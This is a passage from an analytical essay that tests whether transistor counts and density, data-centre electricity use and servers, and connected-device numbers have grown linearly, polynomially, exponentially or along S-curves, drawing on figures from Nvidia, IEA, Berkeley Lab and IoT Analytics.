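Burg and Ausubel write in their discussion that transistor density over the past decade "conforms to a linear trend". This is the clearest statement in the literature that something about transistors has grown polynomially. However, they report neither a linear fit nor a score for comparing one with the exponential and logistic curves, and they did not test higher-degree polynomials.

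Their supporting evidence is a chart of average transistor size (the reciprocal of density), which shows the shrinkage slowing since 2000. If the size axis is linear, exponential growth in density would also look like a slowdown, because each halving removes less area than the one before. For example, a transistor that halves in area every 33 months goes from 100 units to 50, then 25, then 12.5.

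The data are also limited. Intel stopped reporting transistor counts and die sizes in 2014, and for later chips Burg and Ausubel had only unofficial estimates that they could not confirm. By then Intel was also having trouble with its 10-nanometre process, but that is better evidence about Intel than about the industry. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's recent GPUs.

Those GPUs allow a rough test. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives the area of each of Rubin's two dies as around 800 mm². With 336 billion transistors in total, that is about 210 million per mm², or 21 to 26 times the level at which Burg and Ausubel's last wave levels off. Here is what several curves would have predicted for the 13 years between 2013 and 2026:

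| Curve for density | Predicted growth, 2013 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line from zero in 2003 | 2.3-fold |
| Power curve from 1959 (degree 7.5) | 5-fold |
| Zhang's slowing exponential | 21-fold |
| Exponential, doubling every 33 months | 26-fold |
| Actual, from Intel's chips to Rubin | 21- to 26-fold |

The straight line is steeper than linear growth would have been, because it starts from zero in 2003, when density was already well above zero. The other three curves all match the average growth from 1973 to 2013. So even if density grew linearly for a while, it didn't continue to, and a polynomial that starts with the first chips also does badly unless its degree is much higher.

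Comparing Intel's processors with Nvidia's GPUs could exaggerate the growth because their designs differ, but Nvidia's chips alone give a similar result. The C870 had about 1.4 million transistors per mm² in 2007, and density has grown 150-fold in the 19 years since, doubling every 32 months.

None of this refutes Burg and Ausubel's broader argument. They thought another wave was due and suggested that demand from AI might pay for it. They also fitted a logistic curve to the midpoints of the six waves, which they call a "speculative leap", and projected that density would stop growing after one or possibly two more waves. If each wave raises density tenfold, Rubin's density is already past the end of one and about a third of the way through another on a logarithmic scale. Their ceiling would then be at most around 1 billion transistors per mm², less than five times Rubin's density, and it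 should be clear within ten years whether they were right.

Zhang's curve makes the logarithm of density proportional to t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943, whereas a pure exponential would make it proportional to t. Under Zhang's formula, percentage growth declines year after year, but density still eventually outgrows every polynomial. A slowdown is therefore not enough to show that growth is polynomial.

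The formula's growth rate falls very slowly, though. If density doubled every two years in 1975, the formula would have it doubling every 2.3 years by 2022, but Zhang says the actual doubling time had passed three years by then. Zhang also shows the fit only on a chart, without a goodness-of-fit score, so the case for this formula is weak. Its forecast for 2026 is close to the plain exponential's, and Rubin's density can't be used to tell which is better.

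### Transistors per chip and recent AI chips

Transistor counts for whole chips seem to have grown much as Moore's revised forecast predicted. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Rubin has 336 billion, which implies average growth of 1.41-fold a year over 55 years, or a doubling every 2.0 years. Two endpoints can't establish the shape of the curve between them, but *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), which plotted products from several manufacturers, found that counts were still rising exponentially. It also found that shrinking transistors was no longer enough to keep up with Moore's law, and that the largest GPUs had kept pace partly because their dies were getting bigger.

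That source of growth has since run out. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once, and dies of around 800 mm² are close to the limit. In 2024 Nvidia got around this by joining two dies with a very fast link and selling them as one GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that smaller dies would also have fewer defects, so splitting a chip can save money.

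| Nvidia GPU | Year | Transistors per GPU | Dies | Transistors per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 1 | 80 billion |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 208 billion | 2 | 104 billion |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | 2 | 168 billion |
| **Annual growth factor** | **2022 to 2026** | **1.43** | | **1.20** |

(The H100's count is from Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), and the others are from Nvidia.) The number of transistors per GPU has doubled every 1.9 years, slightly faster than Moore's law, while the number per die has doubled every 3.7 years. The dies are all about as large as they can be, so density has grown at the same rate as transistors per die, which fits Zhang's remark about a doubling time of more than three years. The density of Nvidia's GPUs grew by about 33% a year from 2007 to 2022 and by 20% a year since. Two product generations are too few to establish a lasting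 slowdown, especially since density grew unevenly, by 14% a year up to Blackwell and 27% a year from Blackwell to Rubin.

Growth from one year to the next is even more uneven. Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 version, has 208 billion transistors, the same as the original, so the count didn't grow in 2025 and then jumped by 62% in 2026. Transistor counts for Nvidia's flagship GPUs rise in steps, much like those in Intel's record.

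What counts as one chip is partly a matter of convention. Some Nvidia boards of the 2010s, such as the K80, already carried two dies, but the link between them was slow and people thought of them as two GPUs. In 2025 Nvidia said it would start naming its racks after the number of dies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*, so the Rubin rack became the NVL144. By January 2026, Nvidia was calling it the NVL72, after its 72 two-die GPUs. Cerebras makes a single chip the size of a dinner plate. Burg and Ausubel put its count at 1.2 trillion transistors, more than three times Rubin's, though it came out years earlier.

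Nvidia's Vera, a 2026 general-purpose processor that works alongside Rubin, has 227 billion transistors, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026). In 2025, Nvidia also planned to release Rubin Ultra, with four full-size dies, in the second half of 2027. If each die had as many transistors as one of Rubin's, Rubin Ultra would have 672 billion, double Rubin's count in about a year without any improvement in density.

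### The logistic curve for graphics chips

Jin and colleagues forecast that GPU transistor counts would approach saturation after 2035, based on just 34 yearly averages. They fitted only a single logistic curve to this series, without trying an exponential or polynomial for comparison. They describe the fit as perfect but report no score for it. They scored competing curves only for the number of famous AI systems.

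Thirty-four points are a small sample for estimating a ceiling, and this fit relies mostly on a few of them. Jin and colleagues minimised squared errors in the raw counts, so the largest values dominate. In a series that doubles every two years, the last five yearly values account for 97% of the sum of squares. The curve therefore depends almost entirely on GPUs from about 2018 to 2022, and it could miss the 1980s values by a factor of a hundred without the error showing on a linear chart. A yearly average also changes with the number of cheap models companies release. Sandberg and colleagues showed that logistic fits tend to place the ceiling too low when the data stop before growth has clearly slowed. The forecast for 2035 might still be right, but this fit gives little reason to expect it.

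### Which curve fits which quantity?

| Quantity | Period | Growth | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, all dies included | 1971 to 2026 | 1.41-fold a year | Exponential |
| Transistor density | 1959 to 2026 | Doubling time up from 17 months to about 3 years | Slowing exponential, perhaps made up of S-shaped waves |
| Price per transistor, fastest Nvidia GPUs | 2007 to 2025 | Down about 11% a year | Unknown, as only the endpoints are compared |
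| Performance of a single processor core | 1985 to 2005 | 1.41-fold a year | Exponential, then much slower |
| 16-bit performance of Nvidia GPUs | 2007 to 2025 | 1.62-fold a year | Roughly exponential |

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted only an exponential curve to get the growth rate in the last row, so their fit doesn't test whether the growth is exponential. The rate does show that the speed of AI chips has grown faster than their transistor count, mostly because of circuits designed for AI.

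Linear growth has the weakest support. It may describe the density of Intel's processors for about a decade, but later chips from other companies are about ten times denser than the straight line predicts. The claim is about transistors per chip, and for that quantity a low-degree polynomial can be ruled out. The count has doubled about 27 times since 1971 at a fairly steady average rate, and ten steady doublings are enough to rule out a cubic.

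Growth in transistor counts could become polynomial. If density stopped improving, a chip could gain transistors only by adding silicon, and a company that added two dies to its GPU every two years would have linear growth. Most of the value of Moore's law would also be lost, because an extra die of the same kind costs about as much to make as the first. The second die already accounts for a factor of 2 in the 4.2-fold rise in transistors per GPU between the H100 and Rubin.

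## How has cloud infrastructure grown?

How much cloud infrastructure has grown depends on whether one counts buildings, servers, computing work, electricity or money. According to one study, the number of applications running in the world's data centres rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while the electricity those data centres used rose by about 6%. Statistics rarely separate cloud data centres from those that firms run for themselves, so most of the series below cover both.

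### Buildings and their capacity

Data centres are hard to count. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated in *Compute at Scale* that there were 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide, of which 335 to 1,325 had a capacity above 10 megawatts (both ranges are 70% confidence intervals). The top of the second range is about four times the bottom, a difference equal to about 14 years of growth at 10% a year, so estimates this imprecise can't show whether the growth rate is changing.

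The number of data centres also doesn't measure their size. A typical new data centre in 2023 had a capacity of about 20 megawatts, while companies now plan sites of a gigawatt (about 50 times as much) or more. The number of hyperscale data centres could therefore grow linearly while their total capacity grew exponentially.

In the United States, colocation sites used the largest share of data-centre electricity in 2024, about 48%, compared with 36% to 40% for hyperscale sites, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). At a colocation site, a landlord provides the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines. Some colocation sites are as big as hyperscale ones and have a single large tenant.

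Capacity is a better measure, and the best recent evidence on it comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that uses satellites to track the construction of data centres designed for AI. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which is equivalent to growing at least 2.1-fold a year. For data centres of every kind, projects planned at the start of 2026 would at least double installed capacity if they were all built, but companies won't build them all. Pilz and Heim thought in 2023 that total capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year even if demand for AI exploded. That still looks right for data centres as a whole, though not for those built for AI.

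### Servers

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that the United States had 16.3 million servers, the computers inside data centres, in service in 2018 and 30.9 million in 2024. That is an annual growth factor of 1.11. A straight line through the two figures gives 23.6 million servers for 2021, the midpoint, and an exponential gives 22.4 million. These differ by 5%, so the two curves fit about equally well.

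The laboratory estimates the number of servers in use from shipments and an assumed lifetime for each machine. Its assumed lifetime for ordinary servers rose from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 years in 2023, which alone would raise the estimate by about 30% if annual shipments stayed the same. Without the 4.2 million servers that had AI chips in 2024, the estimated stock grew by about 8.6% a year from 2018 to 2024. Dividing each year's stock by the assumed lifetime suggests that shipments of ordinary servers grew by only about 4% a year.

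Forecasts of server shipments look more polynomial than anything else in this field. Smith and colleagues use market data that put American shipments at 5.9 million servers in 2024, with forecasts of 9.1 million for 2028 and 10.6 million for 2030. Annual shipments increase by 0.8 million a year until 2028 and by 0.75 million a year after that, which is almost a straight line, so percentage growth falls from 11% a year to 8%. However, the forecast for 2028 is already 20% higher than the one the laboratory used two years earlier.

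The amount of computing a server does also changes over time, so the number of servers can stay steady while the work they do grows rapidly. In 2018 only 7% of shipped servers had a single processor, and by 2028 about 30% will, because one processor with up to 192 cores can now do the work of two older ones. Other servers hold more chips. An Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs counts as 18 servers, or four GPUs per server.

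### Why work rose sixfold while electricity barely rose

The opening comparison comes from *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), which Eric Masanet and four colleagues published in *Science*. Governments don't compile statistics on data-centre electricity, so Masanet and his colleagues had to model it. Masanet and Lei (2020) explain in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that there are two ways to do this.

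Masanet and colleagues used a bottom-up method. They estimated how many servers, storage drives and network devices were installed in each type of data centre, multiplied each number by the average power the device draws, and added the electricity for cooling and other overheads. A quicker method scales up an old bottom-up estimate in line with something easier to observe, such as internet traffic or investment. Masanet and colleagues found almost no rise in data-centre electricity use since 2010, whereas several widely quoted studies that used the quicker method had concluded that it might have doubled.

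| World data centres | Growth, 2010 to 2018 | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 25-fold | 1.50 |
| Internet traffic | More than 10-fold | At least 1.33 |
| Compute instances | More than 6-fold | At least 1.25 |
| Electricity | 1.06-fold, to 205 TWh | 1.007 |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A compute instance is roughly one application running on a server. The number of instances measures work better than the number of machines, but it doesn't count operations, and an instance on a 2018 processor could do more work than an instance on a 2010 processor. The table gives only the two end years, so we can't tell from it whether any of these quantities grew exponentially.

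Electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year because servers and storage drives became more efficient and companies moved applications from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which use much less electricity for cooling.

The third reason was virtualisation, software that lets one server run many applications as if each had its own machine. It saves electricity because a server draws a lot of power even when idle. Suppose a server draws 300 watts when busy and 90 when idle. Three servers, each busy 10% of the time, draw 333 watts on average. One server doing the same work is busy 30% of the time and draws an average of 153 watts, less than half as much.

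Electricity use is a poor guide to how fast the cloud is growing because it depends on both the amount of computing work and the electricity used per unit of work. If work grows 25% a year and electricity per unit falls 20%, total electricity use stays level, since 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. A plateau in electricity use is therefore not evidence that the cloud has stopped growing. If the fall in electricity per unit slows to 10%, total use grows 12.5% a year, even though work is growing no faster.

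Some of the savings also came from cutting overheads, which has a limit. The standard measure of overheads, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so it can't fall below 1. Smith and colleagues estimate that the American average fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024. Cutting it from 1.55 to 1 would offset only about two years of 25% annual growth in computing work.

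### Electricity since the plateau

Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand, especially from AI, might soon outrun efficiency. American figures suggest that this had already begun. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024) found that data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, hardly grew from about 2010, and was about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. In 2017 the number of servers began to rise, and servers with GPUs for AI became numerous enough to affect total electricity use, which reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023.

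The 2026 update lowers the recent figures slightly, mainly because companies had shipped fewer GPUs than the earlier data showed. It estimates that electricity use rose 14% to 192 TWh in 2024, and that it grows 22% to about 234 TWh in 2025 and 29% to about 302 TWh in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 figures are partly projections, since the main shipment data stop in the third quarter of 2025.

Data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, after their use grew 12% a year for five years, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the 2025 total at 485 TWh.

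| Place | Period | Growth in electricity use per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2000 to 2005 | About 15% | Shehabi and colleagues |
| United States | 2014 to 2018 | 7% | Shehabi and colleagues |
| United States | 2018 to 2023 | 18% | Shehabi and colleagues |
| United States | 2024 | 14% | Smith and colleagues |
| United States | 2025 | 22% | Smith and colleagues |
| United States | 2026 | 29% | Smith and colleagues |
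| World | 2010 to 2018 | 0.7% | Masanet and Lei |
| World | 2019 to 2024 | 12% | IEA |
| World | 2025 | 17% | IEA |

The world figures come from two different models, so calculating growth from one to the other is risky. *How much energy do data centers use?* reports that a review of 258 published estimates found only two research groups with credible global models. For 2020, one group estimated 196 TWh and the other 400 TWh. Measuring from the lower estimate to IEA's 415 TWh for 2024 gives growth of 21% a year, while measuring from the higher one gives 1%. Growth rates calculated within a single model are much safer, because an error that affects every year equally cancels out.

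### Can the data tell the curves apart?

The annual growth rate of American data-centre electricity use has risen since the mid-2010s, from almost zero to 29%. Neither a power curve nor a single logistic curve fits this rise, whatever the degree or starting date, because the growth rate on both can only fall. An exponential with a constant rate doesn't fit either.

Electricity use has grown fivefold since 2016, when an S-curve would have looked very convincing. Use had doubled in five years, slowed, and then stayed level at about 60 TWh, as if it had reached a ceiling. It levelled off because efficiency gains were offsetting the growth in computing work, and that balance could change.

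Over the shorter period since 2019, a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential fit the world's data-centre electricity use about equally well. IEA's figures imply about 235 TWh in 2019. A straight line through that and the 2024 figure gives 451 TWh for 2025, a quadratic power curve gives 457, and an exponential gives 465. IEA's estimate for 2025 is 485 TWh. The exponential comes closest, but the three predictions are within about 3% of one another, and nobody knows the world's data-centre electricity use that precisely.

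The American series covers more years and shows more growth, but a polynomial can still fit it if the curve is allowed to start above zero. Suppose the old load stayed at 60 TWh and a new load began growing on top of it. The next table compares a version in which the new load grows as the square of the time since 2016 with one in which it grows by 40% a year. The estimate for 2023 is the one implied by the 2026 update.

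| Year | Estimate (TWh) | 60 plus a quadratic | 60 plus an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| 2023 | 168 | 179 | 147 |
| 2024 | 192 | 215 | 183 |
| 2025 | 234 | 256 | 232 |
| 2026 | 302 | 302 | 302 |
| 2030 | 649 (projected) | 534 | 1,001 |

Both curves fit to within about 12% up to 2026. The exponential fits better in most years, but this is weak evidence for it because there are so few data points and its error in 2023 is as large as the quadratic's in 2024. By 2030 the curves differ by almost a factor of two, so data from that year should show which fits better. Smith and colleagues' central projection for 2030 is closer to the quadratic, and their full range, 521 to 843 TWh, excludes the exponential. However, they based their projection on forecasts of chip shipments, which have changed a lot from one edition to the next.

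In *Exploding AI Power Use*, Lin, Wijayawardana and colleagues (2024) used Nvidia's revenue to project how much electricity new AI data centres would need. In 2023 they assumed exponential growth. Six months later, after noticing that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been rising by an average of $4.34 billion a quarter, they assumed linear growth instead, which they considered more realistic. The change made little difference to their main result, that the power supply in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, would fall short from 2024. Their original forecast, that AI would raise the growth of the world's data centres from 7.2% to 11.3% a year, now looks low compared with the 17% growth in electricity use in 2025.

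### Spending and revenue

Spending has risen much faster than electricity use. Lin and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together raised their capital spending on data centres by 54%, from $78 billion in 2022 to $120 billion in 2023. For a wider group that includes Meta and some newer cloud companies, the IEA puts planned capital spending at $715 billion in 2026, up 75% in a year. The two groups differ, so the figures don't form a single series, but neither increase suggests that percentage growth is slowing.

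Spending in one year mostly pays for capacity that comes into use later. Spending also rises when equipment gets more expensive. The price of memory chips rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so some of the increase in spending bought no additional computing capacity.

Revenue is closer to what customers get from the cloud, but it is a weak test of the claim. Pilz and Heim valued the data-centre market at about $250 billion in 2023 and expected it to grow roughly 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. That growth is exponential only because the forecast assumes a constant rate. They treat cloud services as a separate market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google made two-thirds of sales.

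Cloud revenue also overlaps with AI compute, which complicates comparing them. AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so a large part of OpenAI's compute budget, for example, becomes other companies' cloud revenue. A chart comparing AI compute with cloud revenue would count that growth on both sides.

### How much of the growth is AI?

Figures for data-centre electricity use and server numbers also include AI, because AI models run in data centres. If AI load grows exponentially, the total must eventually grow exponentially too. AI compute and cloud infrastructure can therefore follow different kinds of curve only if "cloud infrastructure" means the part that doesn't run AI.

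Pilz and Heim thought it infeasible to separate AI data centers from others, since a single building may host both kinds of computing. Servers are easier to separate, and the IEA distinguishes accelerated servers, which contain GPUs or similar chips and mostly run AI, from conventional ones. In 2025 it projected that electricity use by accelerated servers would grow 30% a year until 2030 and account for almost half of a 530 TWh increase in data center electricity use. Growing 30% a year for six years multiplies use by 4.8, so these servers must have used about 65 TWh in 2024. The same calculation for conventional servers, whose use was projected to grow 9% a year and account for a fifth of the increase, gives about 155 TWh. AI therefore accounted for roughly 30% of the electricity that servers used in 2024, before cooling and other overheads.

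The United States had 4.2 million accelerated servers in 2024. If each drew an average of 1 kilowatt, about what Smith and colleagues estimate for servers with custom AI chips, they used some 42 TWh that year, including overheads. At 2 kilowatts each, they used 84 TWh. Subtracting those figures from the national total leaves 108 to 150 TWh for everything else. In 2018 the total was 76 TWh, and AI used little of it. By this rough estimate, AI caused much of the increase since then, but electricity use by ordinary computing also grew, by 6% to 12% a year.

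That range is wide because little has been measured. In 2024 the Berkeley researchers assumed that servers running AI models for users were busy 40% of the time. After talking to people in the industry, they now assume that this share will reach only 20% by 2030. An idle AI server draws about 20% of its rated power, so reducing its busy time from 40% to 20% lowers its average draw from 52% of rated power to 36%. The new assumption therefore lowers the estimate of these servers' power use by almost a third.

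American data-centre electricity use grew by 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, mostly before the boom in generative AI that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022, and then by only 14% in 2024. Growth didn't clearly accelerate until 2025 and 2026. Part of the reason is probably that sales of AI chips took off in 2023, but the new chips joined an existing stock of tens of millions of servers and took time to affect the total. AI was also already using some of the electricity before 2022, so growth before that year doesn't show how the cloud grew without AI.

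When a total combines a large, slow-growing series with a small, fast-growing one, its percentage growth should rise over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI uses 65 TWh and grows 50% a year, while everything else uses 350 TWh and grows 5%. The total grows by 12% in the first year. Five years later it is growing by 29% a year, although both parts are still growing at their original rates. The real series may be accelerating for the same reason, without any change in how ordinary computing grows.

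IEA's figures for 2025 fit this pattern. Electricity use by data centres built for AI grew by 50% that year, against 17% for all data centres. How fast the others grew depends on how large AI's share already was. If AI-focused sites used 15% of the total in 2024, the rest grew by 11%, and if they used 25%, the rest grew by 6%. (Even the 50% is far below the growth of installed AI capacity in FLOP/s, partly because newer chips do more with each watt.)

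Some papers do not separate AI from other data centre use. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* reports that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and has grown at a rate of 0.127 a year since 2015. From these figures, it projects that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. The figures are almost certainly for all data centres. The paper takes them from an IEA database, and the IEA gives the same 1.5% share for data centres of every kind. The paper's chart is titled "Global Data Center Capacity", and the IEA's *Data centre electricity consumption, 2015-2025* (2026), which covers all data centres, also starts in 2015.

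The growth rate may not describe electricity use. In the paper's formula, a rate of 0.127 means growth of 13.5% a year. If data centres' electricity use had grown at that rate to reach 415 TWh in 2024, it would have been about 130 TWh in 2015, a third less than Masanet and colleagues found for 2010. The rate more likely describes capacity, as the chart's title suggests. Either way, the label "AI" makes AI's electricity use in 2024 look several times larger than it was and its growth much slower.

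*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also fails to separate AI data centres from other data centres. It discusses the 118 TWh of electricity that six large technology companies used in 2024 under the heading of AI data centres. But the IEA puts the electricity use of all data centres at just four of those companies, including the ones that serve email and video, at 110 TWh.

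Growth in cloud infrastructure other than AI may now be slowing. Smith and colleagues' central projection is that the United States will have 29.6 million conventional servers in 2030, up from at most 26.7 million in 2024. The number would grow about 2% a year, compared with more than 8% a year from 2018 to 2024, and these servers would use about a tenth of all data-centre electricity in 2030. The IEA's projection doesn't suggest a similar slowdown worldwide, since it has the electricity used by conventional servers growing 9% a year. If the American projection is right, an S-curve near its ceiling would describe conventional servers better than an exponential. However, American data-centre electricity use looked just as flat in 2016, so an apparent plateau may not last.

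## How has the number of connected devices grown?

Connected devices come closer to growing polynomially than the other resources in the claim. By one widely used count, the world has added an average of 1.8 billion devices a year since 2016, and the number added each year showed no clear upward trend until perhaps very recently. But the record is short, and the totals depend heavily on what counts as a device. They also don't measure how much computing each device can do.

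### What counts as a connected device

Most counts today cover the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning objects with a network connection, such as cars, electricity meters, thermostats and factory machines. The research firm IoT Analytics (2024) counts only active devices and leaves out computers, phones and tablets.

Phones and computers used to be the majority of connected devices. IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) put the total at 21.7 billion for the end of that year, including 11.7 billion IoT devices, and called the market for the other 10 billion "quasi-saturated". If that group has stayed at 10 billion, all devices together grew by about 8% a year from 2020 to 2025, while IoT devices grew by 13%. Adding a constant 10 billion doesn't change the number of devices added each year, so linear growth in IoT devices would still look linear in the total, but exponential growth would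 no longer look exponential.

Whether wired sensors are counted makes an even larger difference. IoT Analytics counts a factory gateway as one device, no matter how many sensors connect to the internet through it. In 2023 there were 23.4 billion of these wired sensors and other end devices, more than the 16.6 billion devices in the main count.

Other firms define connected devices differently. The table compares 2018 totals from IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2018* (2018), Cisco's *Here's what you need to know about digital transformation*, Digital TV News' *IoT now numbers 22 billion devices, but where is the revenue?* (2019), which reports research by Strategy Analytics, and Printed Electronics Now's *IHS Markit identifies top trends driving the IoT in 2018 and beyond* (2018).

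| Research firm | What it counts | Devices in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IoT Analytics | IoT devices | 7 billion (mid-year) |
| IoT Analytics | All connected devices | 17 billion (mid-year) |
| Cisco | All networked devices | 18.4 billion |
| Strategy Analytics | All devices connected to the internet | 22.0 billion |
| IHS Markit | IoT devices, on its own definition | Over 31 billion (forecast) |

The two figures for IoT devices differ by a factor of more than four, about as much as IoT Analytics' count has grown since 2016. Comparing an early figure from one firm with a late figure from another can therefore greatly overstate or understate growth.

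Estimates for 2025 still differ. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* gives 22.3 billion IoT connections, while *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026) gives just over 4 billion. Ericsson's total includes 17.5 billion short-range connections, which Saunders probably leaves out.

### Ten years of counts

The next table gives the longest yearly series that uses roughly one definition. The figures from 2020 on are IoT Analytics' own, with the latest taken from IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). The 2025 figure was a forecast in that article, but IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026) repeats it. The earlier figures are less reliable because they come from DemandSage's *Number of IoT Devices*, which compiles other firms' statistics, though they agree with IoT Analytics' count of 7 billion for mid-2018.

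| End of year | IoT devices (billion) | Added during the year (billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.6 | | |
| 2017 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2018 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 31% |
| 2019 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
| 2020 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 2021 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 2022 | 14.3 | 2.1 | 17% |
| 2023 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 16% |
| 2024 | 18.5 | 1.9 | 11% |
| 2025 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 14% |

(The growth figures use the rounded counts, so some differ by a percentage point from the ones IoT Analytics published.)

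The number of connected devices has not followed an exactly linear, quadratic or exponential curve. Linear growth would add the same number of devices each year, quadratic growth would raise that number by a fixed amount each year, and exponential growth would keep the percentage increase constant. Percentage growth fell from about 30% a year before 2019 to about 13% since, which is hard to reconcile with a single exponential. The number added each year has been steadier, apart from a dip in 2020 and 2021 that IoT Analytics attributes to the pandemic and a chip shortage.

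Over all ten years, a straight line fits much better than an exponential, with a BIC score about 18 points lower when both curves are fitted to minimise percentage errors. It also fits better than a quadratic, by about 6 points. The evidence against the exponential is weaker than the odds of several thousand to one that an 18-point difference would normally imply, because the errors aren't independent (the dip lasted two years) and the result depends on four second-hand figures.

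Without those four figures, the answer depends on the starting year. An exponential fits better than a straight line by about 7 points from 2020 to 2025, but worse by about 6 from 2021 to 2025. This is because growth was weak in 2021, and including it makes later growth look like an acceleration. A quadratic that starts from zero in 2007 also matches every count since 2020 to within 4%. These curves are usually hard to tell apart when a series has barely doubled.

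So linear growth is tentatively the best description of the past decade, but it can't describe the years before that. The fitted line reaches zero in 2014, when people were already using connected devices. IoT Analytics reports that connections over mobile and other long-range networks grew 43% a year between 2010 and 2019.

There is no count yet for the end of 2026. The number of devices will reach 23.3 billion if it rises by 2.2 billion, its average annual increase since 2021, or 23.8 billion if it grows by 13%. IoT Analytics has revised past figures by almost as much as the gap between these two projections, so the 2026 count won't be enough to tell whether growth is linear or exponential.

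The count for 2030 might show whether the number of connected devices is growing exponentially or linearly. IoT Analytics forecasts nearly exponential growth, with 39 billion devices by 2030, which requires 13% growth every year. SOAX's *How many devices are connected to the IoT?* starts from a lower base and forecasts only 31.2 billion in 2030. Its growth is nearly linear, with between 1.9 and 2.4 billion devices added every year from 2023 to 2034, so its percentage growth falls from 14% to 6%.

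### Why adoption should follow an S-curve

Models of how products spread often assume that people take up a product after seeing others use it. The number of new users then depends both on how many people already have the product and on how many potential users are left:

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number in use, dN/dt is the number added per year, and r and K are again the initial growth rate and the ceiling. The solution is the logistic curve. The number added each year peaks when N reaches half the ceiling and then shrinks.

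A logistic curve is almost straight in the middle. As N rises from 30% to 70% of the ceiling, the number added each year stays within 16% of its peak. Fast percentage growth before 2019 and roughly steady additions since then are therefore about what one would expect from a logistic curve approaching its midpoint. Such a curve would also explain why the straight line doesn't fit earlier years.

The number of connected devices is limited by the number of potential owners multiplied by the number of devices each would want. For phones, this limit is easy to estimate. Ericsson (2024) put mobile subscriptions at 8.46 billion in 2023, slightly more than one per person, and expected them to grow by only 1% a year until 2029. The number of devices of one type can also fall when something better becomes available. ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reported in *Broadband subscriptions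 pick up in 2021* (2021) that landlines peaked at 19 per 100 people in 2006 and had fallen to 11 by 2021.

The number of people doesn't limit the number of IoT devices, so the upper limit is much harder to estimate. It depends on how many objects are worth connecting, which rises whenever connecting them gets cheaper. Transforma Insights (2026) expects inventory management, mostly electronic price labels on shop shelves, to be one of the two largest uses by 2035. Twenty years ago, few people would have included shelf labels in an estimate of the limit. IoT Analytics expects growth to slow after 2030, as fewer objects worth connecting remain, but doesn't expect saturation until well after 2035.

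The data don't determine the ceiling either. A logistic curve through the counts for 2016, 2019 and 2022 levels off at about 17 billion devices, which the actual count passed in 2024. One through the counts for 2017, 2021 and 2025 levels off at 45 billion. The lower ceiling is the kind of error Sandberg and colleagues warned about, in which a temporary slowdown is mistaken for the approach to a limit.

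Individual technologies and countries give better evidence of S-curves than the world total does. NB-IoT, a mobile network standard for simple devices such as water meters, grew by 75% in the year to mid-2021. By 2025, an IoT Analytics analyst wondered whether it would settle into "low single-digit growth". Newer standards were taking over some of its uses, so the world total could keep rising even if NB-IoT slowed.

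The total number of devices on mobile networks may be past its fastest growth. It doubled from 2.1 billion in 2021 to 4.2 billion in 2025, according to Berg Insight's *Global Cellular IoT Connections Up 22% to Reach 2.1 Billion in 2021* (2022) and Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026), which reports a later Berg Insight study. The average increase was more than 0.5 billion a year, but only about 0.4 billion devices were added in 2025, about the same as in 2021. Annual additions must therefore have risen and then fallen, as they do around the midpoint of a logistic curve.

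Growth in 2025 varied widely between operators. China Mobile's connections, which make up over a third of the world's total, grew by 5%, while Airtel's in India grew by 115% from a much smaller base. If India adopts connected devices on the scale that China has, global growth could pick up again.

### Fifty billion devices by 2020

Around 2010, Ericsson and Cisco both forecast that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020. The actual number in 2020 was about 21 billion including phones and computers, and 11 billion without them. IoT Business News describes 50 billion as an early expectation for devices on mobile networks alone. If the forecast covered only those devices, it was almost 30 times too high, since Berg Insight's figures imply there were 1.7 billion of them at the end of 2020.

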